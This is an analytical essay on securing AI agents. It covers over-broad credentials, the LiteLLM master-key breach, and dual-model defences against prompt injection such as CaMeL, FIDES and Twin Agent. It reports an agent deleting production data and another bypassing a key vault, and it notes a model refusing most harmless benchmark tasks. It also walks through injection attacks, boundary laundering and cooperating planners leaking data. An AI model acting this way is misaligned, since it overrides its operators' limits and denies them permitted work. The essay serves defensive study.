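Developers have reason to give agents this much access, because the permissions a task needs can change as the agent works, as with the failed build described earlier. An agent that stops at each missing permission leaves much of the work to the developer. But an agent that retrieves more data to work with also has more to disclose. There is some evidence of this trade-off in a study reported by LeadDev of agents that handle company data, in which higher task completion often went together with more privacy violations.

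At PocketOS, narrower access would have had little downside. A task in staging did not need a token for managing domains, let alone the authority to delete production data. Without the token, the agent would have had to stop at the credential mismatch and ask someone, which is what Crane wanted it to do.

The burden of restricting an agent varies widely with the kind of access. Companies rarely delete production volumes, so a 48-hour delay is a minor inconvenience. Restricting what agents can read is more disruptive, because they read constantly and often can't tell whether a file is relevant until they open it. A team can give the agent an environment that contains only test keys and invented data and let it read everything there, but maintaining that environment is a burden for a company as small as PocketOS. The objection is strongest for faults that appear only in production. A read-only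 login lets an agent investigate them, but it also exposes customers' data to the agent. None of these studies compared the same agents on the same work with broad and narrow access, so the overall burden is unknown.

Instructions can also make an agent's code worse. With Dhuri's rules file, Codex CLI's score on hidden tests of its code fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores barely changed. The file included a line requiring protection against repeated requests, and Codex CLI added that protection in places where the tasks didn't need it. A filter that refuses particular requests does not affect how an agent writes code, but, as Dhuri acknowledges, someone has to list those requests in advance. Deleting a production volume would be an obvious entry, but a complete list for a whole company would be much harder to write.

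Railway now recommends that agents connect through a service where the user logs in and selects the workspaces and projects the agent may use. The agent gets a short-lived token, and no key stays on the disk. An agent with access to the production project can still misuse whatever the service's fixed set of tools allows there, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that these tools make it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". The service is still a clear improvement on the arrangement at PocketOS, because the user decides on the agent's access while setting up the agent, whereas Crane had unknowingly decided it when creating a token to manage web addresses.

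## The LiteLLM gateway and the keys it holds

The agent at PocketOS found a powerful token because someone had left it in a file the agent could read. A model gateway keeps one kind of key, the API keys for language model providers, off the machines where agents run. Agents and ordinary applications send their requests to the gateway, which holds the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. The gateway checks who is calling, forwards the request with the right provider's key and records the cost. Each caller has only a limited key issued by the gateway, which no provider accepts.

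LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies run on their own machines. Cornelißen points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) that a gateway holds the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. In October 2026, an intruder published a malicious version of LiteLLM that collected those keys. The intruder had got in with a master key that the gateway's maker, also called LiteLLM, leaked in May and never revoked.

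### What the master key and the limited keys can do

An operator sets one master key for the gateway and uses it to create the limited keys, which LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* calls virtual keys.

| | Master key | Limited key |
|---|---|---|
| Models it can call | All that the gateway offers | Those on the key's list |
| Spending and request rate | Can change the limits on other keys | Up to the limits set for the key |
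| Managing keys, users and teams | Yes | Depends on the role of the key's owner |
| Expiry | None | Optional |
| How to revoke it | Replace it and restart every copy of the gateway | Send one request to block it |

The third row is easy to misread. The gateway checks the key itself to determine which models it can call, but checks the role of the key's owner to determine which management functions it can use. A key that lists one cheap model can therefore create new keys without that restriction if its owner is an administrator. A reviewer who read only the list of models would badly underestimate what the key can do. The operator can prevent this access by also listing the functions the key may use.

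Some gateways have no limited keys. LiteLLM's documentation describes a simpler setup without a database, in which every request authenticates with the master key, so every agent behind the gateway would hold that key.

The gateway stores only a hash of each limited key, which lets it check the key but not recover it. It has to send provider keys to the providers, so it stores those in a form it can decrypt. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* explains that the gateway encrypts them with a separate "salt key" if the operator has set one, and otherwise with the master key. If there is no salt key, anyone with the master key and a copy of the database can read every provider key in it without contacting the gateway.

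### Whose key leaked, and why it opened GitHub

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the investigators' own report, identifies the leaked key as the master key to LiteLLM's deployment of its Agent Platform. The company used this program, which is separate from the gateway, to run coding agents, so in the terms used here it is an orchestrator. The headline of The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) could suggest that the key belonged to a gateway, but the article itself gets this right.

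The orchestrator held a GitHub token because its agents worked on GitHub. *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog*, by LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, describes an agent that picked up engineering tickets and proposed code changes, with 160 proposals closed and 43 open after three weeks. That job probably needed only a token that could push work branches and open pull requests in a few repositories. LiteLLM instead gave the platform an unrestricted token from the account of the owner of its whole GitHub organisation. GitHub treats this kind of token as having already passed two-factor login, so it does not ask for a second factor before sensitive changes.

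On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository with the master key in it. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but they did not revoke the master key. An intruder used it on 10 October. The key stayed valid for at least 136 days after the leak, and LiteLLM knew about the leak for nearly all of that time. Staff would have found the mistake if they had tested whether the platform rejected the old key, a check that Cline's staff also needed.

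The intruder's access then grew in steps. The master key gave access to the platform, which held the owner's GitHub token. With that token, the intruder could run jobs in LiteLLM's build system, which had access to the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and to keys for several other internal systems. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) independently dates these jobs to 10 October. The Hacker News reports that the intruder deleted the job records within minutes.

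### An approval rule that the owner could switch off

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company built a new release pipeline, with isolated environments and stricter separation of releases, after attackers published two malicious versions in March. Some of these controls worked at first in October. Strict approval rules blocked a change that the intruder proposed to the release repository in the normal way, but the intruder then used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off.

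A second control, release approval, failed because LiteLLM had relaxed it. Normally one engineer starts a release and a special account, usable only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. That week LiteLLM wanted to release more often, so it let any engineer approve a release that another had started. The intruder held two engineers' tokens and used one to start a release and the other to approve it.

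This looks like the two-key lock that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but the same build system had access to both engineers' tokens, and such a lock works only if a thief can't get both keys in the same place. The physical device would have met this condition much better, but Jensen and Wang point out that the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove the requirement for it too. They believe the intruder preferred the engineers' tokens because disabling the rule would have left more conspicuous records.

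The weakest point was therefore the unrestricted token on the orchestrator, because anyone who held it could switch off the approval rules.

### What the malicious release took

LiteLLM's pipeline published version 1.107.0 on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, blocked it at 13:23, and LiteLLM had removed the container images by 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though, as with Cline, this is not a count of machines.

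The release collected environment variables, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines it ran on. Cornelißen reports that it also took provider keys from the gateway's database. Storing the keys in one place had made them easier to steal together. Within about four and a half hours of the release, someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

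The release had a genuine signature because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed it. In November, LiteLLM began signing releases without a stored key. Like npm's trusted publishing, signing this way would not have stopped an intruder who controlled the pipeline.

LiteLLM's response shows how much access one orchestrator's key had given. The company removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account. It then began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and outside suppliers, including those that investigators had no reason to think the intruder had accessed.

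### Ten agents and one master key

Suppose a company runs ten agents through a gateway. Each agent has its own key, limited to two models and $20 of spending a day. If one key leaks, the thief can spend up to $20 a day on those two models until the company blocks the key. The other nine agents keep working, and no agent can spend another's budget.

Someone with the master key can raise all ten budgets, add models to any key, or create an eleventh key without limits. If Aᵢ is the authority that limited key i gives, then

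A(master) ⊇ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A₁₀

and the master key also carries the authority to rewrite each Aᵢ. Dividing the work among a hundred limited keys would not change this. The agents are separate from one another only as long as none of them can reach the master key. If one agent runs on the gateway's machine and can read its environment variables, that agent has the authority of all ten.

To compare the benefits and drawbacks of centralising keys, suppose that each machine holding a key has an independent 2% chance per year of exposing it (an invented figure). The company could copy one provider key to all ten agents, give each agent its own provider key, or use the gateway.

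| Arrangement | Chance per year of losing all ten agents' access | Chance per year that any key leaks | What one agent's leaked key allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider key, copied ten times | 18% | 18% | Everything the provider key allows |
| Ten separate provider keys | Almost zero | 18% | One agent's access, within the provider's limits |
| Gateway with ten limited keys | 2% | 20% | Two models and $20 a day |

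The first figure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, because any of the ten machines can expose the shared key. With a gateway, only the gateway's machine can expose everything. The chance that some key leaks rises slightly because there is an eleventh machine to protect.

The gateway is much safer than copying one key everywhere. Compared with ten separate provider keys, it limits the common, smaller leaks more tightly but makes the worst outcome much more likely. The real increase in that risk is probably larger, since a gateway is a more attractive target than any one agent. The machines are also not fully independent, because a malicious package that all eleven install could take everything under any of the three arrangements.

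### What a company gains from one control point

The gateway helps considerably when the threat is a misbehaving model. It enforces the budget and the list of allowed models regardless of what the model outputs. If an agent starts making strange requests, the log shows which key it used, and the operator can block that key alone. The operator can also replace a provider key once, in the gateway, instead of finding every agent that has a copy.

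A central service can also enforce rules about the keys themselves. LiteLLM shows how to require that every limited key expire within seven days, using one check that runs whenever someone creates, edits or renews a key. A separate setting, off by default, replaces the user identifier in each chat request with one derived from the calling key. A provider that uses this identifier can then trace abuse to a key even if the agent supplies a false one.

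These benefits depend on the gateway's own code being secure. LiteLLM has fixed a flaw in the step that checks callers' keys, as well as two serious flaws that required a valid key to exploit. Those two matter for agents because every agent has a valid key, and a capable model may be able to start an attack with only a limited one. Until a fix in March, the gateway's central logging could also expose callers' credentials by copying them into spending logs and monitoring records that other people could read.

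Companies are also putting more behind the gateway. LiteLLM now offers a single control point for models, tools and other agents. The gateway's limits and log then cover actions with larger consequences than a model call, but an attacker could also do more with a stolen master key. Credential brokers, which make authenticated calls for agents, have the same tradeoff.

### Arrangements that reduce the cost

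LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* recommends separate, limited keys for each production workload, few administrators, no use of the master key by applications, and a private network for the gateway where possible. The private network gives the most protection against a publicly leaked key, because a stranger who finds the key cannot reach the gateway, but it gives little protection against an agent already on the network.

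By default, people can log in to the gateway's administration page with a shared password or the master key, so the records don't identify who made a change. LiteLLM advises giving each administrator a separate login and disabling the shared one. This makes changes easier to trace, but programs can still make requests with the master key. For those requests, LiteLLM can accept short-lived signed tokens from a company's login system instead of fixed keys, so a thief has less time to use a stolen token.

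Operators should also make the master key easy to replace. With a separate salt key, they only need to change the master key and restart the gateway. Without one, they must also re-encrypt the stored provider keys, and a mistake can make those keys unreadable. An operator who fears causing an outage may put off revoking a leaked master key. Changing the salt key, however, means entering every stored credential again.

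Two further measures limit the damage from a compromised gateway. A company can run several gateways with different provider keys, so that a stolen master key exposes five agents instead of ten, and it can set spending caps with the providers, which the gateway's administrator key cannot change. Both add administrative work, which companies adopt gateways partly to avoid. Operators should also pin the exact version they run. In October, several general container tags, including "latest", pointed to the malicious release, so a machine set to fetch the newest version would have received it.

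None of this would have helped much with the token on LiteLLM's Agent Platform, because that token itself needed narrower permissions. The company had already found that agents there were leaking keys into code and chat messages. Dholakia and Jaffer moved the real keys into a vault outside the agent's environment, but the agent bypassed this protection without any outside attacker and saved the keys in its memory. They then changed the vault to send each key only to one approved host.

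That restriction controls where a key is sent, but an owner's token sent to GitHub still allows anything the owner can do there. A token limited to proposing changes in certain repositories, without permission to alter build jobs or release rules, would have restricted both the agent and the thief who later held the master key.

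## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

A gateway or a vault can hide keys from an agent, but the agent can still use them, so it matters what the agent has read before it does. Cline's issue-sorting agent read text from strangers and could also run shell commands. Several designs avoid this combination by splitting the agent into two models. One plans the work and calls the tools but never sees text that a stranger might have written. The other reads that text but has no tools.

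This is privilege separation, as in OpenSSH, but the privileged part is a language model instead of a small program that people can inspect.

### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which processes untrusted content. An ordinary program, the controller, sits between them. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1, which the controller gets from the quarantined model and stores as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2. The privileged model receives only the variable names, not the email or its summary, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot reach it.

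Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answer in one case, when the answer comes from a fixed list and the controller has checked it, because a list entry cannot contain a hidden instruction. Willison still called the whole solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

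This design also has a gap, because a hidden instruction can change what a variable contains even though it cannot add a step to the plan. If the privileged model's plan calls for Bob's email address and the quarantined model returns an attacker's, the controller will send Bob's document to the attacker.

### How CaMeL tracks each value

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this gap by recording where every value came from. The planner, its privileged model, receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and uses them to write a complete program in a restricted form of Python. The reader, its quarantined model, extracts values from untrusted text when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how the interpreter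 tags each value the reader returns and how a policy, written as a Python function, checks the tags before each tool call. Each tag records the value's source and who may read it.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts an example from CaMeL's paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. The planner might write:

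```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an outsider has added a line to the notes telling any model that reads them to give the outsider's address as Bob's. The reader returns that address, and the interpreter continues until the last call.

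| Call | Where its values came from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | The user's request | Runs |
| Ask the reader for the address and title | The notes, which other people can edit | Runs, and the interpreter tags both answers as coming from the notes |
| Fetch the document | A title from the notes | Runs, because it only reads |
| Send the email | An address from the notes, and a document that only staff may read | Stopped, because the outsider may not read the document |

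This outcome depends on a policy that checks whether the recipient is one of the document's permitted readers. Willison describes a different policy, which requires the user to approve the email unless the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. That policy also stops the outsider, but it interrupts the user even when nobody has tampered with the notes, because the address still comes from them. When the notes are intact, the first policy lets the email through if Bob already has access to the document. If Bob asked for the document because he lacks access, the user has to step in under the first policy too.

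Neither policy protects the title. A hidden instruction could make the program fetch a different document and send it to Bob, and the interpreter would allow this as long as Bob has permission to read that document.

Tracking can also block harmless actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which checks such designs with machine-verified proofs, includes a plan in which the reader drafts a reply to an email while it has the user's private notes. Without tags, a hidden instruction can get the reader to quote the notes in the reply. Tags stop that reply from being sent, but the system also refuses to send a reply when the reader ignored the notes, because it cannot detect whether the reader used them.

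### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel service and bank. The attacks are instructions planted in the data that the tools return. Hu, Jacob and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Twin Agent* (2026). The undefended agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of the tasks. Hu and colleagues had reduced the planner's maximum number of attempts from ten to three to save computation. They report that the completion rate in CaMeL's own paper was about 35%.

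Other reruns found broadly similar results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks got past CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed about 40% of the tasks, with an average attack success rate of 0.4%. All the successful attacks were in the travel tasks, and they may have been wrongly counted as successes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that in CaMeL's own evaluation, the benchmark counted a travel attack as successful because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

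Much of this protection comes from the policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* tested CaMeL with its policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and CaMeL's developers acknowledge that this burdens users.

### Why the protection stops at the edge of an agent

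CaMeL protects one agent, but a pipeline has several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL without policies. They asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the orchestrator behaved correctly, because the planted text stayed inside variables that their planners never saw. But the orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that it can arise in any hierarchy of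 two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, provided that the agents can use one call's result in the next.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. The message channel carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The other channel carries tagged values, which the receiving planner cannot see. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each setting's tools among several agents.

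| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks, undefended | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

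No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The few attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent all used boundary laundering. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks with no defence and 84.4% with either defence.

The loss is smaller for the strongest models, so the 30% to 40% completion rates in the reruns partly reflect the models used. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional loss from multi-CaMeL modest for those models, which is fair for Fable 5. But GPT-5.5 still lost about 20 percentage points in total, and the defence didn't improve its security on this benchmark because it had already resisted every attack without one. The defence could still help against attackers who adapt, since the benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance. Peters-Gill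 and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

Multi-CaMeL does roughly what the issue reader's fixed form did in the four-stage example, except that under Multi-CaMeL the issue reader could pass on the whole bug report. The code writer's planner could not read that report, even though it needs to understand the bug.

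### What a planner loses by not reading

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can make another call, but CaMeL's program can only follow branches the planner thought of in advance. The planner also needs exact descriptions of what each tool returns, because it has to write code to process output it hasn't seen. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued with that data.

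This design cannot handle some tasks at all. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a planner cannot write the steps in advance if they are in the untrusted text. Software repair is close to this case. Hu and colleagues tested a strict version of the two-model design, in which the reader could send nothing to the model that edits the code, on bug reports from real projects. This version fixed none of the bugs, presumably because the editing model never learned what was wrong.

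AgentDojo may understate the difficulty, since many of its tasks have predictable steps. On *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more dynamic tasks, all the defences tested lost a lot of utility. The best completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn.

FIDES, developed at Microsoft and described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner read untrusted data when necessary. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it would make the planner's context less trustworthy. The planner can open a variable, but the system then treats the whole context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. The planner can also send the reader a yes-or-no question. The answer conveys only one bit, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it. The evaluation didn't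 include this feature. With GPT-4o and policies on, Costa and colleagues found no genuine successful attacks, compared with 152 against an undefended agent. FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of the tasks, depending on the setting, while the undefended agent completed between 70% and 99%.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair because, in practice, companies make undefended agents ask a person before each consequential action. The paper instead counts the tasks that agents can finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every such action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and the paper's own agent, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and tells the planner the policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

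PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text before the planner opens it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user then answers one question instead of ten. But a user who vouches for an email with a hidden instruction in it has approved whatever the planner does as a result.

### Twin Agent's short hints

Hu and colleagues base their design, Twin Agent, on the observation that an instruction usually has to be long to mislead a recent model, while a helpful hint can be short. Twin Agent uses two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but cannot take privileged actions. The Safe Agent takes those actions and never sees the untrusted text directly.

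At each step, the Explore Agent reviews what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next. Because the Explore Agent can see what information the Safe Agent already has, it needs to send only what is missing. A hint can have at most 100 characters, or 200 on AgentDojo. A separate detector blocks hints that look like injected instructions, and the Safe Agent is instructed to treat hints as background information. In software repair tasks, the Safe Agent can run commands and edit the code, but only the Explore Agent can read the bug report.

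| Test | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Twin Agent | Successful attacks, undefended | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair with planted instructions | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

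On average, Twin Agent completed twice as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL, with almost no loss of measured security. Completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack tasks but rose on the other three sets. Software repair under the 100-character limit cost about twice as much as it did with an undefended agent.

Hu and colleagues also built an attack specifically for Twin Agent, since the earlier ones were not designed with it in mind. They ran an automated search for short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent, and planted an instruction telling the Explore Agent to pass them on. The Explore Agent complied every time. At least one hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 runs, and in 11 runs (4.7%) the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted. When the researchers repeated those 11 runs five times each, the attack never worked again, so they attribute the successes to chance.

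Chance is little comfort if an attacker can keep trying. Anyone can file bug reports on a public project. If each had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁵ ≈ 0.51

The character limit also applies per hint, not per task, so up to 3,000 characters could cross in 30 steps. In the software tests, longer hints improved both the agent's work and the attacker's chances. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee. In CaMeL, by contrast, a hidden instruction cannot reach the planner if the interpreter works correctly.

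### Mistakes and injected text

Separating the models protects against mistakes only incidentally. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude misunderstandings and other model errors from the scope of their design. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to amounts and dates, but the descriptions were in hidden variables. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policies allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

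CaMeL has an advantage here because its program is written before any tool runs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that standard security analysis can then check whether the plan fits the user's goal. A fixed program would also have made it harder for the agent at PocketOS to start searching for a token halfway through a task in staging. The protection is partial because CaMeL's planner can write a new program after a failure.

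These designs were made to counter prompt injection, and CaMeL handles it well. In the effective-authority calculation, the reader starts with no permissions and gains only influence over the values and branches that the planner's program bases on its answers. Harmful text can still travel along a permitted path. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) describe a plan to summarise a report from the web and email it to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website cannot change the plan but can put a phishing message in the email, which a policy that checks only the recipient would let through.

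A user's request can also defeat the division. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two trials without policies, CaMeL's planner didn't read the file, but it wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and used the file's text to choose among them.

### When the planner itself misbehaves

As Kolluri and colleagues state, CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy and that only outside data is hostile. A misbehaving planner breaks this assumption, and it can cause harm without a hidden instruction because it writes the program. However, the interpreter and the policies are ordinary software, and some of their limits hold even when the planner misbehaves.

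| What the planner's program does | Does CaMeL stop it? |
|---|---|
| Calls a tool that the operator did not provide | Yes |
| Sends a private document to an address the planner made up | Only if a policy checks who may read the document |
| Uses a token from a file | Only if a policy covers where tokens come from and the interpreter can see the token |
| Deletes data unrelated to the task | Only if a policy restricts deletion |
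| Sends one of two fixed messages depending on a private fact | Not reliably |

The second row depends on a policy choice that seems minor when prompt injection is the only threat. Under the policies Kolluri and colleagues use, a tool that sends data out may run if every recipient may read the data, or if the planner decided on the call in a trusted context. The second condition lets users share a document with someone new. Costa and colleagues justify it on the grounds that such a disclosure "can be assumed to be intentional", but the planner may intend a disclosure that the user does not. A planner that sees only the user's request is always in a trusted context, so it could send any document to anyone. Requiring both conditions would prevent this, but the user would then have to approve every legitimate disclosure to a new reader.

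A more basic limit is that tags show only where a value came from. If the planner itself writes the name of a volume to delete, that name counts as trusted. The request that deleted PocketOS's database would therefore pass any policy that checks only origins. To stop it, a policy would have to restrict the action itself, for instance by requiring a person's approval before any deletion in production.

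Tracking could have done more with the PocketOS token, because the interpreter would have tagged it as coming from a file, and a policy could refuse any credential with that tag. But this works only if the program passes the token to a tool as a separate value. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL assumes tools with clear meanings, such as "send an email". A shell accepts any command, and a single command can read a file and use its contents. The interpreter would have access only to the text of the command, so tracking offers the least protection to coding agents, which need it most.

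The last row of the table concerns information that leaks through the program's choices. A program can use the reading model to check whether a private document mentions a merger, then send a message containing 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Neither number came from the document, but the recipient learns the answer. Costa and colleagues deliberately do not cover such leaks, because preventing them would block too much legitimate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter tracks only some of them. A prompt injection can use this channel only if the plan already contains a suitable branch, but a misbehaving planner can write such a branch and repeat it.

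Not seeing the data hinders a misbehaving planner. OpenAI's agents got into the package registry by trying things, looking at the results and trying again. CaMeL's planner would struggle to do this because it learns little beyond whether its program failed. The designs that let the planner see more so that it can get more work done also remove this obstacle. Twin Agent goes furthest, because its Safe Agent runs shell commands and sees their output when repairing software. The detector checks only the hints, so nothing in the design restrains a Safe Agent that misbehaves on its own.

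The division is weaker still if the planner and reader are copies of one model and act together. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model as planner and reader in every agent, and Costa and colleagues did the same in FIDES. If both copies work toward the same forbidden result, the planner can write a program with many branches and let the reader, which has seen the data, choose between them. CaMeL's policies still apply to every call, because they don't rely on either model's judgement. Twin Agent's detector looks for injected instructions, so it may miss a hint between cooperating copies that doesn't resemble one.

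The copies may also communicate outside the program. Multi-CaMeL covers calls from a parent agent to its children and the children's replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared storage and direct messages between other agents to future work. OpenAI's agents used shared storage for their message boards.

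## Credential brokers and delegated tokens

CaMeL's interpreter cannot track a token that a shell command reads from a file. Keeping long-lived keys where the agent cannot read them is a more direct protection. A credential broker does this by holding the key and making the authenticated call for the agent. Alternatively, the agent can receive a token that expires soon and identifies both the agent and the user it works for. With either arrangement, the agent at PocketOS would have had no long-lived key to find. Neither arrangement determines what the agent is allowed to do with its access.

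### How a broker makes a call

The LiteLLM gateway brokers one kind of key, and a broker for GitHub or a database works in much the same way. The agent's request names a connection, such as "GitHub", and the broker adds the key and sends the request to the address the operator registered for that connection.

In the effective-authority calculation, a broker removes the key's permissions from C, the credentials the agent can read, and adds some or all of them to S, the actions services will take at the agent's request. The broker's rules therefore determine how much authority the agent loses. If the broker runs every request, the agent loses none, as with the orchestrator that held every token in the four-stage example.

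### Corvic's test of its own vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a broker called Corvic Security Vault, run on 27 September 2026. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, so they have a commercial interest in a good result. However, they report one failure and describe the study as small.

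Two experiments each gave code in the vault's sandbox a single connection and ran a fixed list of checks, each with an expected result. The first experiment used FRED, an economic data service, and mainly looked for places where the key might be exposed. The second used GitHub and also tested whether the code could log in through the vault.

| What the code tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Log in to GitHub without having a key | Worked, because the vault added the key |
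| Find a key in its environment variables | None of the 20 variables contained one |
| Find a key in 12 usual file locations | None of the files existed |
| See the key in its own prepared request to GitHub | The request had no login header |
| Get the key back from three services that repeat whatever they receive | No key came back |
| Use the connection at OpenAI, an unrelated service | OpenAI reported that the login was missing |
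| Get cloud credentials from the machine's local service | Both addresses timed out |

The last check matters because Hugging Face's workers could reach such a service, and the intruders used it to act as the machine.

Kenney and colleagues counted 16 checks, all with the expected result. The count excludes the request to FRED, which failed because the connection was set to send the key in a header and FRED requires it in the URL. The researchers scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure, which is reasonable, but the 16 checks seem to include the successful GitHub login.

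The failure also weakens the first experiment. Showing that the vault doesn't send a key to the wrong service means little unless it also sends the key to the right one, and only the GitHub experiment showed that it does.

The results are decent evidence that ordinary code won't stumble on the key. They provide little evidence about whether the vault would stop a capable model that looks for a way around it. The checks did not cover redirects from an approved address to another, or destinations controlled by an attacker. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used package registry. A broker is likewise a service that every agent can contact, so agents could look for flaws in it too.

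### What a broker does not prevent

A broker prevents the theft of a key but not the misuse of calls it permits. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this in their ratings of eight threats, which multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. They judge that the vault reduces the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduces the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15, because the vault doesn't change what the key allows.

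If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker, the agent could not have found the token in a file. But if the agent had a Railway connection for its work in staging, it could still have asked the broker to delete the volume. The broker would have added the same account-wide token to the request, and the data would have been lost just as quickly.

| Can a misbehaving agent do this? | Key in its environment | Broker that forwards any request | Broker with a list of allowed requests |
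|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the key for other agents | Yes | No | No |
| Keep its access after the operator disconnects it | Yes, until someone revokes the key | No | No |
| Delete a production volume | Yes | Yes | Only if the list allows it |
| Make an allowed request for a bad purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even a broker that forwards every request lets the operator cut off one agent without replacing the key if something goes wrong. It also makes it harder for agents to pool credentials, because they cannot post a key that none of them has. But an agent connected to the broker could still make calls for the others, and OpenAI's agents were already carrying out assignments they had read on a message board.

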